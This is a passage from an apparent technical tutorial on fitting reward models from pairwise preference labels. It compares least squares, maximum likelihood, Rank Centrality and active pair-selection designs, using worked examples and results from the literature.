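The same equations describe an electrical circuit in which each compared pair is a wire with resistance 1/n_e, so pairs with more comparisons conduct better. Actions 1 and 3 are connected by a wire of resistance 1/10, in parallel with two wires of resistance 1/100 in series through action 2. The combined resistance, called the effective resistance, is 1/60, which is also the smallest value of Σ u_e²/n_e. The weights are the currents that flow when one unit enters at action 1 and leaves at action 3, with 5/6 going through action 2 and 1/6 going directly. This holds in general because current divides among the wires in the way that minimizes the total power lost,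 and the power lost in each wire is its current squared times its resistance.

The circuit replaces the list of 109,601 routes with one number. Two actions can have a small effective resistance even if nobody compared them directly, as long as several well-used routes join them. Adding a wire never raises a resistance, so extra comparisons of any pair never increase the minimized sum.

Converting a resistance into a variance requires the success rates. If they were all one half, each log-odds would have a variance of 4/n_e, and the variance of an estimated difference would be four times the effective resistance. For actions 1 and 3, the standard error would then be 0.26, compared with 0.28 under the actual success rates.

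Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama (2019), in *Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, prove that resistance limits the accuracy of any method, including ones that don't use least squares. Annotators compare each pair in the graph k times. The algorithm fits the log-odds by least squares and takes exponentials to get a positive quality score for each item. For large k, the relative error of these scores is at most about b√(Ω_max/k), apart from logarithmic factors, where b is a bound on the ratio of the highest quality to the lowest and Ω_max is the largest resistance between any two items when each wire has a resistance of 1. They also show that no algorithm can guarantee an error below about √(Ω_avg/k), where Ω_avg is the average resistance. The two limits differ by the factor b, which is about 7.4 if the rewards lie between −1 and 1, and by the gap between the largest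 and average resistance. Shah et al. (2016), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, had earlier derived bounds from the Laplacian's eigenvalues for a wider class of models that includes BTL.

### What the fit leaves over

Least squares has to change the observed log-odds to make them consistent. In the running example, the direct and indirect estimates for actions 1 and 3 differ by 1.079, and the fit spreads this discrepancy over the three pairs:

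| Pair | Count | Observed log-odds | Fitted difference | Residual | Count × residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 100 | 0.995 | 0.905 | 0.090 | 9.0 |
| 2 and 3 | 100 | 0.490 | 0.400 | 0.090 | 9.0 |
| 1 and 3 | 10 | 0.405 | 1.304 | −0.899 | −9.0 |

The pair with a tenth of the comparisons gets ten times the correction. The values in the last column all have the same size and form a cycle from 1 to 2 to 3 and back to 1.

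Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008) show in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* that this happens in any dataset. Their method, now known as HodgeRank, is the same least squares fit, with each pair weighted by the number of people who compared it. Its inputs can include average differences in star ratings or the log-odds of the Bradley-Terry model. They prove that the residuals, weighted by count, always consist of circular flows. They split these flows into inconsistencies within triangles of compared items and those that appear only around longer loops. They argue that if most of the residual comes from triangles, the order of closely ranked items is unreliable, but the order of items far apart in the ranking can still be trusted.

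Jiang and colleagues call the size of the residual a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking. But a residual also contains sampling error, so its size means little until it is compared with what chance would produce. For actions 1 and 3, the residual of −0.899 is large compared with the direct estimate of 0.405, but the discrepancy of 1.079 between the two routes has a standard error of 0.71. Chance alone would produce a discrepancy at least that large about 13% of the time, so ten labels can't show whether these preferences are really inconsistent.

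Jiang and colleagues also consider minimizing weighted absolute errors instead of squared errors, which makes the fit less sensitive to outliers. In the running example, this method would put the whole discrepancy on the pair with ten comparisons, where it adds least to the total weighted error. The estimate for actions 1 and 3 would be 1.484, the same as if they had never been compared directly.

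### The missing factor p(1 − p)

The weights so far depend only on the number of comparisons, n, but the large-sample variance of an estimated log-odds is 1/(n p(1 − p)), so a lopsided pair should get less weight than a close one with the same count. Chen and Tan leave out the factor p(1 − p) because their proof replaces each pair's variance with an upper bound C/n, where C depends on L but is the same for every pair.

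An older method keeps the factor. Berkson (1944), in *Application of the logistic function to bio-assay*, transformed the death rates of animals at different doses of a drug so that they lay on a straight line, then fitted the line by least squares. The version with weights n p(1 − p), where the observed success rate replaces p, is called minimum logit chi-square. It was attractive because it was fast. According to *methods of estimating the ld 50 in quantal response data*, it needed only one cycle of computation, whereas maximum likelihood needed repeated cycles.

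In the running example, Berkson's weights are 19.7 for the pair (1,2), 23.6 for (2,3) and 2.4 for (1,3). With them, the estimated difference between actions 1 and 3 is 1.287 instead of 1.304. Both estimates have a standard error of 0.276, so the missing factor makes no practical difference in this example.

A larger test gives a similar result. Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama (2020), in *Minimax Rate for Learning From Pairwise Comparisons in the BTL Model*, simulated networks of 100 to 125 items whose rewards spanned a range of about 3. Every compared pair had the same count, so weighting by counts is the same as plain least squares, and any difference between the methods comes from the factor p(1 − p). Including it usually gave the best results, but only by a few percent. (Anyone implementing their method should note that the printed objective divides each squared error by the square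 root of the estimated variance. Their solution formula divides by the variance itself, which is correct.)

The factor matters more when the routes with the most comparisons pass through lopsided pairs. Suppose two answers are equally good, and each beats a terrible third answer 95% of the time. Annotators compared each good answer with the terrible one 100 times, but compared the good answers with each other only 50 times. Judged by counts alone, the direct and indirect routes are equally precise, so RL-LOW averages them equally. The large-sample formula then gives a standard error of 0.35 for the difference in reward between the good answers. The 50 direct comparisons alone would give 0.28, so the 200 extra labels make the estimate worse. With Berkson's weights, the same labels reduce the standard error to 0.26. Developers who compare every new answer with one weak baseline would produce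 such data.

The possible effect of the omission depends on the range of the rewards. If L = 1, p(1 − p) is at least 0.105, so the count weights are wrong by a factor of at most 2.4 relative to one another. If L = 2, the factor can reach 14.

Weights that use the observed success rate pull estimates towards zero when counts are small. After ten comparisons, a 5–5 record gets a weight of 2.5, a 9–1 record gets 0.9 and a 10–0 record gets zero, so pairs that look closer than they are by luck have too much influence. Al-Sarraf and Young, in *Properties of Estimators of Parameters in Logistic Regression Models*, simulated fits with a single explanatory variable and found that weighted least squares underestimated the slope in nearly all cases. They also tried modified weights that stay above zero for unanimous records, such as 0.83 for a 10–0 record. This version had the largest bias but the lowest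 variance of the four methods they tested.

Hendrickx and colleagues handle unanimous pairs in the 2020 paper by replacing zero wins with half a win and subtracting half a win from a perfect record. This is harmless when k is large, as they assume. When k is 1, it turns every record into a tie, so the log-odds are zero for every pair and the labels have no effect on the estimates.

Count weights avoid this problem because a pair compared once always has a weight of one. A reasonable compromise is to fit the rewards with count weights, compute p(1 − p) from the fitted differences, and fit again. A repeated version of this procedure performed about as well as the other methods in simulations by Hendrickx and colleagues.

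### When the counts don't affect the estimate

The estimates depend on the counts only through their relative sizes, so multiplying every count by ten while keeping the success rates fixed leaves the estimates unchanged. It also divides the standard errors by √10, or about 3.2.

If only one chain of compared pairs connects two actions, even the relative counts have no effect on the estimate. For example, if nobody had compared actions 1 and 3 directly, the fit could match both remaining log-odds exactly, and the estimated difference between actions 1 and 3 would be 1.484 for any counts that gave the same success rates. The counts would still affect the standard error, which is 0.31 with 100 comparisons of each pair. Raising the count for actions 1 and 2 to 10,000 lowers it only to 0.21, because the uncertainty about actions 2 and 3 remains.

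In many preference datasets, each prompt has just two answers. If actions are unrelated, there is only one route between the two answers, so the prompt's count doesn't affect the estimate. With linear rewards, the counts do affect it, because many prompts provide evidence about the same weights θ.

Weighting by counts also makes no difference when all the counts are equal. In Chen and Tan's simulation, every pair of actions had the same share of the comparisons, so the simulation tests least squares on clipped log-odds but not whether weighting by counts improves the estimates.

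A single ranking of nine responses, split into pairs as in InstructGPT's data, is an extreme example of equal counts, with every clipped log-odds at 2L or −2L. For unrelated actions, the least squares reward of a response is then

r(i) = 2L × (wins − losses) / 9.

With L = 1, the best response gets 1.78, the next 1.33, and so on down to −1.78 in equal steps of 0.44. The steps would be the same even if the top eight responses were nearly identical and the ninth were nonsense. This scoring method is the Borda count, a voting rule based on candidates' positions on each ballot. Jiang and colleagues point out that their least squares method extends it to data with missing comparisons.

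More prompts don't solve the problem if each pair still gets only one label. Suppose the true difference is 1 in every pair. The better action wins 73.1% of the time, so the clipped log-odds average 2L × (0.731 − 0.269), or 0.92L. As the number of prompts grows, the estimate therefore approaches about 0.92 if L is 1 and about 4.6 if L is 5. Chen and Tan's guarantees don't cover this case, because they assume each pair's share of the comparisons stays fixed as the dataset grows, so every compared pair eventually has many labels.

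## Maximum likelihood and other estimates from the same counts

Least squares first converts each pair's success rate into log-odds, which works badly when a pair has only one or a few labels. Maximum likelihood skips this step and finds the rewards under which the recorded labels are most probable.

Take one state, and let p(i,j) be the probability that the model gives to i beating j. The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability of all the labels, with one term for each compared pair:

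ℓ(r) = Σ n(i,j) [B(i,j) log p(i,j) + (1 − B(i,j)) log(1 − p(i,j))].

The expression in brackets is largest when the fitted probability p equals the success rate B. When p and B differ slightly, the expression is below its maximum by about (B − p)²/(2p(1 − p)). The log-likelihood multiplies this difference by the pair's number of comparisons, so the same difference lowers the log-likelihood ten times as much for a pair with 100 comparisons as for a pair with 10.

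### Expected wins equal actual wins

Raising r(i) by a small amount raises p(i,j) at the rate p(i,j)(1 − p(i,j)). This factor cancels when one differentiates the logarithms, which leaves

∂ℓ/∂r(i) = Σ_j n(i,j) [B(i,j) − p(i,j)].

At the maximum, the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to each action's reward is zero. Since n(i,j)B(i,j) is the number of times i beat j, this means each action's expected wins under the fitted model equal its actual wins.

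In the running example, action 1 won 79 comparisons, action 2 won 89 and action 3 won 42. Action 2 has the most wins only because it took part in 200 of the 210 comparisons.

For unrelated actions, these totals and the comparison counts fully determine the maximum likelihood estimates. Suppose that action 1 had beaten action 2 in 76 of 100 comparisons, 2 had beaten 3 in 65 of 100, and 1 had beaten 3 in only 3 of 10. Annotators would then prefer 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1. But the totals would still be 79, 89 and 42, so maximum likelihood would give the same rewards. The least-squares estimate of the difference in reward between actions 1 and 3 would change slightly, from 1.304 to 1.335. Checking whether the model is true therefore requires the results for each pair of actions, not just the total wins.

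With linear rewards, the maximum likelihood condition becomes Σ n_e x_e (B_e − p_e) = 0, with one equation for each feature. Maximum likelihood therefore pools labels across pairs before converting them to log-odds. When there are many pairs, each with one label and a true reward difference of 1, least squares approaches 0.92 or 4.6, depending on the assumed bound L. If all those pairs have the same feature difference, maximum likelihood approaches the correct value of 1.

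### The loss for neural reward models

Developers usually train a neural reward model by minimizing a cross-entropy loss. For one label, this loss is

−log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)),

where σ is the sigmoid. The 100 labels for actions 1 and 2 contribute 73 copies of −log p and 27 copies of −log(1 − p), which is minus that pair's term in the log-likelihood. So minimizing the total loss is maximum likelihood, and training on individual labels weights each pair by its count automatically. Replacing a pair's labels with a majority vote would lose this weighting and turn a 73% success rate into 100%.

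*Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) contrasts two uses of this likelihood. A public chatbot arena had more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 language models, which is enough to estimate a separate reward for each model. In reward modeling, annotators typically compare each response only once, so N responses give N/2 comparisons, but estimating N separate rewards from random pairs takes at least on the order of N log N. A reward model therefore has to predict rewards from features that responses share.

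### Computing the estimates

The equations for the optimum have no general closed-form solution. Zermelo's method writes π(i) for exp(r(i)) and W(i) for the total wins of action i, and rearranges the condition into an update:

π(i) ← W(i) / Σ_j [n(i,j) / (π(i) + π(j))].

Repeating the update for each action in turn leads to the maximum, if there is one. M. E. J. Newman's *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* rearranges the same condition differently. With w(i,j) for the number of times i beat j, the new update is

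π(i) ← Σ_j [w(i,j) π(j) / (π(i) + π(j))] / Σ_j [w(j,i) / (π(i) + π(j))].

Both methods reach the same estimates, but Newman's is often much faster. On simulated data with 1,000 players and 50,000 games, Zermelo's method took an average of 1,270 passes through the players and Newman's took 12. On data from a study where people judged which of two faces was older, using 9,097 photographs, Zermelo's method took 911 passes and Newman's took 22. In the running example, starting from equal rewards, Newman's method takes two passes to bring all three differences within 0.01 of the solution, and Zermelo's takes nine.

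Newman's update has to use each new value immediately. Han, Lu and Xu (2026), in *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model*, show that it can fail to converge if all the values change at once. For example, if one action wins 73 of 100 comparisons with another and their rewards start equal, the first simultaneous update gives a reward difference of 1.99 and the second returns it to 0. The estimate keeps alternating between 1.99 and 0, while the correct difference is 0.995. Updating one action at a time gives the correct answer in a single step.

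Newton's method is another option and is usually the fastest for small problems. Each step is a weighted least squares fit with weights n p(1 − p). It uses d + (B − p)/(p(1 − p)) in place of the observed log-odds, where d and p come from the previous fit. This quantity is finite even when B is 0 or 1. In the running example, the estimated difference between actions 1 and 3 is 1.233 after one step and 1.311 after two. The method becomes impractical for large problems because the time per step grows with the cube of the number of actions.

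The solution is close to the least squares result:

| Pair | Actual wins | Expected wins | Difference, maximum likelihood | Difference, least squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 73 | 71.1 | 0.901 | 0.905 |
| 2 and 3 | 62 | 60.1 | 0.411 | 0.400 |
| 1 and 3 | 6 | 7.9 | 1.312 | 1.304 |

Actual and expected wins differ by 1.9 on every pair. These differences cancel when summed for each action, as the count-weighted residuals do in least squares.

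### When the estimates are finite

L. R. Ford proved in 1957 that finite maximum likelihood estimates exist, and are unique up to the added constant, if, for every split of the actions into two groups, each group has beaten the other at least once. If one group won every comparison between them, raising its rewards further would always make the labels more probable.

The maximum likelihood estimate of a difference in reward can be infinite even when every action has both won and lost. Suppose that actions 1 and 2 each beat the other sometimes, as do 3 and 4, but 1 and 2 won every comparison with 3 and 4. Then the estimated difference in reward between the two groups is infinite.

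Maximum likelihood can give finite estimates even when some pairs are unanimous. Suppose action 1 beat action 2 ten times in ten, 2 beat 3 ten times in ten, and 3 beat 1 once in ten. The log-odds of the first two pairs are infinite, so least squares needs clipping or added wins. Maximum likelihood gives differences of 2.31 for each of those pairs and 4.62 between actions 1 and 3. These estimates are finite because of action 3's single win over action 1, and their sizes depend heavily on it.

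A single ranking of nine responses fails Ford's condition because the top response never lost. A prompt with two unrelated answers and one label also fails it. Adding an imaginary win and an imaginary loss against an average opponent for each action makes the condition hold for any dataset.

With linear rewards, the estimates are also infinite if some set of weights gives the winner of every pair a higher reward than the loser. Such weights always exist when the feature differences are linearly independent and each pair has one label. With 768 features, this can easily happen with a few hundred pairs. Zhu and colleagues avoid infinite estimates by limiting the length of the weight vector, which is another assumption that doesn't come from the labels.

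### Standard errors from the Fisher information

The Fisher information measures how sharply the log-likelihood curves around its maximum. Differentiating the log-likelihood a second time gives

I = Σ n_e p_e (1 − p_e) x_e x_eᵀ.

For unrelated actions, this matrix is the Laplacian of the comparison graph with each pair weighted by n p(1 − p) instead of n. The circuit calculation therefore still works, and the effective resistance between two actions now equals the large-sample variance of their estimated reward difference.

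In the running example, the weights at the fitted probabilities are 20.5 for actions 1 and 2, 24.0 for actions 2 and 3, and 1.67 for actions 1 and 3. The route from 1 to 3 through 2 has resistance 1/20.5 + 1/24.0 = 0.0904. In parallel with the direct connection, the total is

1 / (1/0.0904 + 1.67) = 0.0785.

The standard error is the square root of the variance, 0.28. An approximate 95% range for the difference is 0.75 to 1.87, so action 1 should beat action 3 between 68% and 87% of the time. The ten direct comparisons alone gave a range of 30% to 84%.

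With a fixed set of actions, this approximation improves as every pair's count grows. It is less obvious that the approximation holds when the number of actions also grows and the counts are very uneven. In *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, Han, Luo and Xu (2026) prove that the estimated difference for a pair chosen in advance is still approximately normal with this variance, as long as the graph is connected well enough. They also show that the fitted probabilities can replace the unknown true ones.

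### Bounds on the error

A standard error is an approximation. Zhu and colleagues prove a bound for any number of labels n. If the comparisons determine all d weights, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖θ̂ − θ‖_Σ ≤ (C/γ) √((d + log(1/δ)) / n).

The left side is the root-mean-square error in the reward difference, averaged over the recorded comparisons. C is a constant that they don't specify, and

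γ = 1 / (2 + exp(−M) + exp(M)),

where M is the largest reward that their assumptions allow. This is p(1 − p) for a pair whose rewards differ by M.

The factor 1/γ in the bound comes from the curvature of the log-likelihood. Because the labels are random, the log-likelihood has a slope of order √(d/n) at the true rewards. Its slope is zero at the estimate, so the error is roughly the slope at the true rewards divided by the curvature. Each label contributes curvature p(1 − p), which is smallest for the most lopsided pair. The bound uses this smallest value for all pairs, even if most of them are nearly even.

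Zhu and colleagues assume that rewards lie between −M and M, so two rewards can differ by as much as 2M. The exponents in γ should therefore contain 2M, as they do in their later theorem on rankings split into pairs. With that correction, 1/γ is 9.5 for M = 1, 57 for M = 2 and about 22,000 for M = 5.

The bound is loose even for M = 1. In the running example, it is 1.6 with C = 1 and δ = 0.05, while the typical error computed from the Fisher information is 0.21. The bound also applies to an average, in which the pair of actions 1 and 3 has a weight of only 10/210. Multiplying the bound by √(nR), where R is the effective resistance computed from the counts, gives a bound on the error for a single pair. This factor is 1.87 for actions 1 and 3, and it can be very large for two actions with only weak links between them.

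The lemma extends an earlier result by Shah et al. for unrelated actions. They prove that once n is large enough, no method can guarantee a mean squared error below a constant times d/n in this average, and that maximum likelihood achieves this rate. The rate is the same for every connected comparison graph, but the constants depend on the reward range. If that range is unbounded, the worst-case error of any method is infinite, because an action that won 100 comparisons out of 100, for example, could be ahead by 6 or by 60.

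Errors in the rewards themselves depend on the comparison graph. Shah et al. bound the total squared error by a constant times d/(λ₂n), where λ₂ is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the Laplacian built from each pair's share of the comparisons. λ₂ is small when few comparisons join one part of the graph to the rest. *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (2017) points out that the upper and lower bounds don't match for some graphs.

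### Recent results for unequal counts

Much of the sharpest theory assumes that every pair has the same chance of being compared. Yang and Ma (2026), in *Graph-monotone entrywise guarantees for MLE and Rank Centrality on general comparison graphs*, drop this assumption. For m actions, they bound the largest error in any reward by a constant times

κ (log m)^(3/2) / √λ,

where κ is the exponential of the reward range and λ is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the Laplacian weighted by counts. The bound applies once λ exceeds a multiple of κ² log m.

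Adding comparisons cannot lower λ, so extra labels on a few popular pairs never worsen the guarantee. The guarantee holds even if someone chooses the extra pairs after seeing the first results, as long as the first batch was connected well enough and labelers answer the new comparisons honestly.

Yang and Ma also resampled votes on 30 language models from the LMArena website. In one design, most comparisons repeated the same pairings within groups of three models. In the other, new pairings linked models across the whole set. Both designs had 1,650 comparisons and included every model equally often. The estimates were more accurate in the second design, where λ was about 95, than in the first, where it was about 8.

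Han, Luo and Xu bound the error for each pair of actions separately. Their bound has one term that depends on the effective resistance between the two actions and another, of order (log m)²/λ, that depends on the whole graph. The second term can dominate when the two actions appear in many comparisons but the actions they are compared with appear in few.

Suppose annotators compare each of 1,000 answers once with baseline A and once with baseline B. Each baseline has 1,000 comparisons, and the effective resistance between them is only 0.002. But if each answer's reward is a free parameter, the estimated difference between the baselines approaches twice the true value as the number of answers grows.

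An answer that beat both baselines or lost to both has an infinite estimated reward and gives no information about how the baselines compare. An answer that beat one and lost to the other must have one expected win under the fitted model, which puts its estimated reward halfway between the baselines. Its fitted log-odds of beating the weaker baseline are therefore half the estimated difference between the baselines. Under the model, the true log-odds that an answer with a split result beat the weaker baseline rather than the stronger one equal the whole difference, so the estimate must be twice the true difference to match them.

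Yang and Ma use a method that avoids this error in a similar problem, estimating the difficulty of test questions from students' answers. Applied to baselines A and B, the method counts each answer that beat A but lost to B as a win for B over A, and each answer that beat B but lost to A as a win for A over B. The answers' own rewards cancel, so the log-odds of these wins estimate the true difference between the baselines' rewards.

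### Average success rates

The simplest alternative is to divide each action's wins by its number of comparisons. In the running example, this gives 79/110 = 72% for action 1, 89/200 = 45% for action 2 and 42/110 = 38% for action 3, which ranks the actions in the same order as maximum likelihood does.

Ranking actions by average win rate fails when some actions face easier opponents. Suppose an excellent answer beat a good one in 62 of 100 comparisons, and the good one beat a poor one in 327 of 400. The excellent answer won 62% of its comparisons and the good one won 38 + 327 = 365 of 500, or 73%, so the good answer ranks first. Maximum likelihood puts the excellent answer ahead by log(62/38) = 0.49. More labels in the same proportions wouldn't correct the average, because the error comes from the choice of opponents.

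Maximum likelihood and average success rates rank actions in the same order when every pair is compared the same number of times. Then an action with a higher fitted reward has a higher expected success rate against each opponent, and therefore more wins. The estimates still differ in size, because average success rates can't exceed 100% and reward differences have no limit. In Chen and Tan's equal-count simulation, counting wins would pick the same action as maximum likelihood. With equal counts, average success rates also rank actions as the Borda count does, so they have a meaning even when the BTL model is false.

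### Rank Centrality

*Rank Centrality* (Negahban, Oh and Shah, 2012) turns the comparisons into a random walk among the actions. In the count-weighted version that Yang and Ma analyze, the walk moves from action i to action j with probability w(j,i)/D, where D is at least the largest number of comparisons for any action. Otherwise it stays at i. It therefore tends to move from losers to winners. The estimated reward of action i is log π(i), where π(i) is the share of time the walk spends at i in the long run.

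This works because, if the success rates exactly follow the BTL model, shares proportional to exp(r(i)) make the flow from i to j equal the flow from j to i. In the running example, the shares are 59%, 24% and 17%, which give reward differences of 0.913 between actions 1 and 2, 0.349 between 2 and 3, and 1.262 between 1 and 3.

The counts matter here too. A walk based only on the success rates would give the ten comparisons of actions 1 and 3 the same weight as the hundred comparisons of each other pair, and the last difference would fall to 0.72.

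The gap between Rank Centrality and maximum likelihood has a simple cause. Writing p(i,j) for π(i)/(π(i) + π(j)), the condition for the long-run shares is

Σ_j n(i,j) [π(i) + π(j)] [B(i,j) − p(i,j)] = 0.

This is the maximum likelihood condition with an extra factor, π(i) + π(j), which gives more weight to comparisons between highly rated actions. In the running example, the factor is 0.83 for actions 1 and 2 and 0.41 for actions 2 and 3, the pair whose estimate is furthest from the maximum likelihood value.

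The two methods agree exactly when the fitted probabilities can match every success rate, for example when the compared pairs form a single chain. Both approach the true rewards as all the counts grow, but their accuracy can differ with finite counts. *Partial Recovery for Top-k Ranking* (Chen, Gao and Zhang, 2020) shows that maximum likelihood is optimal for finding the best k items, while the spectral method, which includes Rank Centrality, in general is not. The numbers of comparisons they need are of the same order but have different constants. In Yang and Ma's LMArena experiment, the two performed similarly.

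One can also remove the extra factor by dividing each count by the current value of π(i) + π(j), running the walk again, and repeating until the shares stop changing. This gives the maximum likelihood estimates.

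## Which pairs to compare, and how often

The estimators so far take the comparison counts as given. Someone planning a dataset has to set these counts by choosing which pairs to show the annotators and how many labels to buy for each.

### What annotators have to compare

With unrelated actions, the comparison graph of each state must be connected, meaning that a chain of compared pairs joins any two actions. Connecting A actions takes at least A − 1 pairs, so S states need at least S(A − 1) pairs. If a state's graph falls into two separate groups, adding a constant to every reward in one group changes no label's probability. The labels can then rank the actions within each group, but they can't show which group contains the best action. (Finite maximum likelihood estimates also require Ford's condition, which depends on who won.)

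When rewards are linear in d features, Chen and Tan require only that the feature difference between any two actions in a state be a linear combination of the feature differences of the compared pairs. Those pairs can come from any state, so d pairs with linearly independent differences are enough for any number of states.

For example, suppose answers have two features, the number of sources they cite and the number of examples they give. In state 1, annotators compare answers P and Q. P has one more source and one fewer example than Q, so the feature difference is (1, −1). In state 2, where nobody has compared any answers, answer X has two more sources and two fewer examples than answer Z, a difference of (2, −2). The reward difference between X and Z must be twice the one between P and Q, so the labels from state 1 determine it. Answer Y has one more source than Z and the same number of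 examples. That difference, (1, 0), is not a multiple of (1, −1), so the labels don't determine the reward difference between Y and Z.

Chen and Tan prove that no algorithm can overcome such a gap in the data. Their argument constructs two reward functions that give every label the same probability but disagree about the best action. In this example, the two could be:

| | First reward function | Second reward function |
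|---|---|---|
| Weight of a source | 1 | −1 |
| Weight of an example | 0.75 | −1.25 |
| Reward of P minus Q | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Reward of X minus Z | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reward of Y minus Z | 1 | −1 |
| Best answer in state 2 | Y | X |

P beats Q 56% of the time under both functions, so the labels have the same distribution under both, and an algorithm chooses each answer with the same probability. Choosing X loses 0.5 under the first function and nothing under the second, Y loses nothing and 1.5, and Z loses 1 and 0.5. The two losses add up to at least 0.5 for every answer, so the expected loss in state 2 is at least 0.25 under one of the functions. If state 2 comes up half the time, the simple regret under that function is at least 0.125, no matter how many labels the algorithm collects.

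The general proof adds to the weights a vector orthogonal to every compared difference, here (−2, −2). This doesn't change the label probabilities, and the vector is long enough to reverse one undetermined gap. Chen and Tan don't require the second function to satisfy the bound L, so a tight bound could occasionally rule it out. Weaker background knowledge may not help. An analyst who knows that extra sources never make an answer worse can reject the second function above, but weights of 0.25 and 0 also fit the labels and also make X the best answer. Comparing one more pair, such as Y and Z, solves the problem.

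### Spreading the comparisons over one state

A connected graph can still give poor estimates. Suppose an analyst has n comparisons to spread over A unrelated actions in one state. Three simple designs differ in effective resistance, which measures how weakly the comparisons connect two actions.

- **All pairs equally.** Each pair gets m = 2n/(A(A − 1)) comparisons. Two actions have a direct connection of strength m and A − 2 routes through one other action, each of strength m/2. By symmetry, no current flows between the intermediate actions. The total strength is Am/2, so the resistance is 2/(Am) = (A − 1)/n.
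- **A hub.** Annotators compare one action with each of the others n/(A − 1) times. The resistance is (A − 1)/n between the hub and any other action, and 2(A − 1)/n between two others.
- **A chain.** Annotators compare 1 with 2, 2 with 3, and so on, n/(A − 1) times each. The resistance between the two ends is (A − 1)²/n.

With ten actions and 900 comparisons, the designs give these results for the worst-measured pair. The standard errors assume every success rate is close to one half.

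| Design | Comparisons per compared pair | Largest resistance | Standard error | Comparisons needed for a standard error of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 20 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 900 |
| Hub | 100 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 1,800 |
| Chain | 100 | 0.09 | 0.60 | 8,100 |

Collecting 20 labels on each of many pairs is therefore better than collecting 100 on each of a few. The equal split makes the largest resistance as small as possible. In any connected graph, the products of each pair's count and its resistance add up to A − 1. (In the running example, the three products are 0.917, 0.917 and 0.167, which add up to 2.) The average resistance over all n comparisons is then (A − 1)/n, and the largest resistance can't be below the average.

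For an analyst who only wants to know how one favorite compares with the rest, a mixture of the hub and the equal split is better than either. The hub and the equal split both give a resistance of 0.01 between the favorite and each other action. Comparing the favorite 52 times with each other action, and each remaining pair 12 times, also uses 900 comparisons but lowers the resistance to 0.0077.

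These rankings can change when one action in a pair is much better than the other. Suppose the ten rewards rise in equal steps and the chain follows their order. With steps of 1, the standard error of the difference between the highest and lowest rewards is about 0.66 for the equal split and 0.68 for the chain. With steps of 2, it is 1.56 for the equal split and 0.93 for the chain, because under the equal split most labels go to pairs whose winner is almost certain. But to build this chain, the analyst would already have to know the order of the actions.

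### Planning all the labels in advance

Zhu and colleagues suggest querying the pair with the largest zᵀV⁻¹z, meaning the pair whose feature difference z is covered worst by past comparisons. They add a small multiple of the identity matrix to V so that the inverse exists from the start. For unrelated actions, this is the pair with the largest effective resistance. In the running example, the resistance is 0.017 for actions 1 and 3 and 0.009 for each of the other pairs. Under this rule, we would compare 1 and 3 until they also had 100 comparisons.

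The formula uses the counts but not the outcomes, so an analyst can plan every comparison before any labeling starts. *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Scheid, Boursier and colleagues, 2024) does this for linear rewards. They argue that waiting for each label before choosing the next pair is impractical with human labelers. Their algorithm takes a large pool of prompts and answers and computes the share of labels each pair should get to minimize the largest uncertainty over all pairs in the pool. The Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem, a classical result on experimental design, shows that the smallest achievable value of zᵀV⁻¹z for the worst pair is d/n. A single state with unrelated actions has d = A − 1 free dimensions, so this minimum is (A − 1)/n, the same value the equal split gives.

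Scheid and colleagues prove that, with d features and n labels, the reward lost on the worst prompt is at most of order d/√n, apart from logarithmic factors, and that no algorithm can guarantee a better rate. The constants in the two bounds differ greatly. With 768 features, the upper bound stays above 2, the largest loss their assumptions allow, until there are about two billion labels, while the lower bound is below 0.002 at 590,000 labels. They report no experiments, so the practical benefit of the method is unknown.

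### Using the labels to choose the next pairs

Past outcomes help in choosing pairs once the criterion includes the factor p(1 − p), because they are used to estimate p, the probability that one action beats the other. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, choose each batch of pairs to maximize the determinant of the Fisher information (D-optimality), which makes the joint confidence region for the weights as small as possible. Adding one comparison multiplies the determinant by 1 + p(1 − p)v, where v is the current variance of that pair's estimated reward difference. The best single comparison therefore has the largest p(1 − p)v, which favors pairs whose reward difference is uncertain and whose outcome is hard to predict.

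These two aims conflict when rewards depend on shared features. Suppose there is only one feature. When a pair's feature values are further apart, a label gives more information about the feature's weight, in proportion to the square of the distance, but the outcome is also more predictable, which reduces the information. The net information is proportional to x²p(1 − p), where x is the reward difference and p is the probability that the better action wins. It peaks at x = 2.4, where p is 92%. A label there gives 2.2 times as much information as a label at x = 1, while a label at x = 5 gives less than a label at x = 1. If the actions are unrelated, each label is most informative about its own pair when the pair is evenly matched.

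Shen and colleagues tested eight selection methods on two datasets from Anthropic, using features from three language models. They used existing reward models in place of human annotators. D-optimality, applied to the features in the reward model's last layer, ranked answers more accurately and was more stable than the other methods. It worked better with small batches and frequent retraining. Allowing comparisons between answers to different prompts usually helped too, although people may find it hard to compare such answers, for example a recipe and a piece of tax advice.

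Holding these features fixed is an approximation, and Liu and colleagues point out that researchers have not fully studied how good such approximations are for deep networks.

*Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) uses D-optimality to choose the pair and the annotator together. Each annotator has a rationality β that multiplies the reward difference, so a label's information is proportional to β²p(1 − p). For a true difference of 1, an annotator with β = 2 provides about twice as much information as one with β = 1. For a difference of 4, the annotator with β = 1 provides about 13 times as much, because the one with β = 2 almost always gives the same answer. Sending every pair to the annotators with the highest β would therefore waste some of their time.

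### Large uncertainty or an undecided sign

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, object to reducing the largest uncertainty. A wide confidence interval that lies entirely above zero already shows which answer is better, while a narrow one that contains zero does not. Their greedy method picks the pair with the largest value of

(half the width of the confidence interval) − |estimated difference|.

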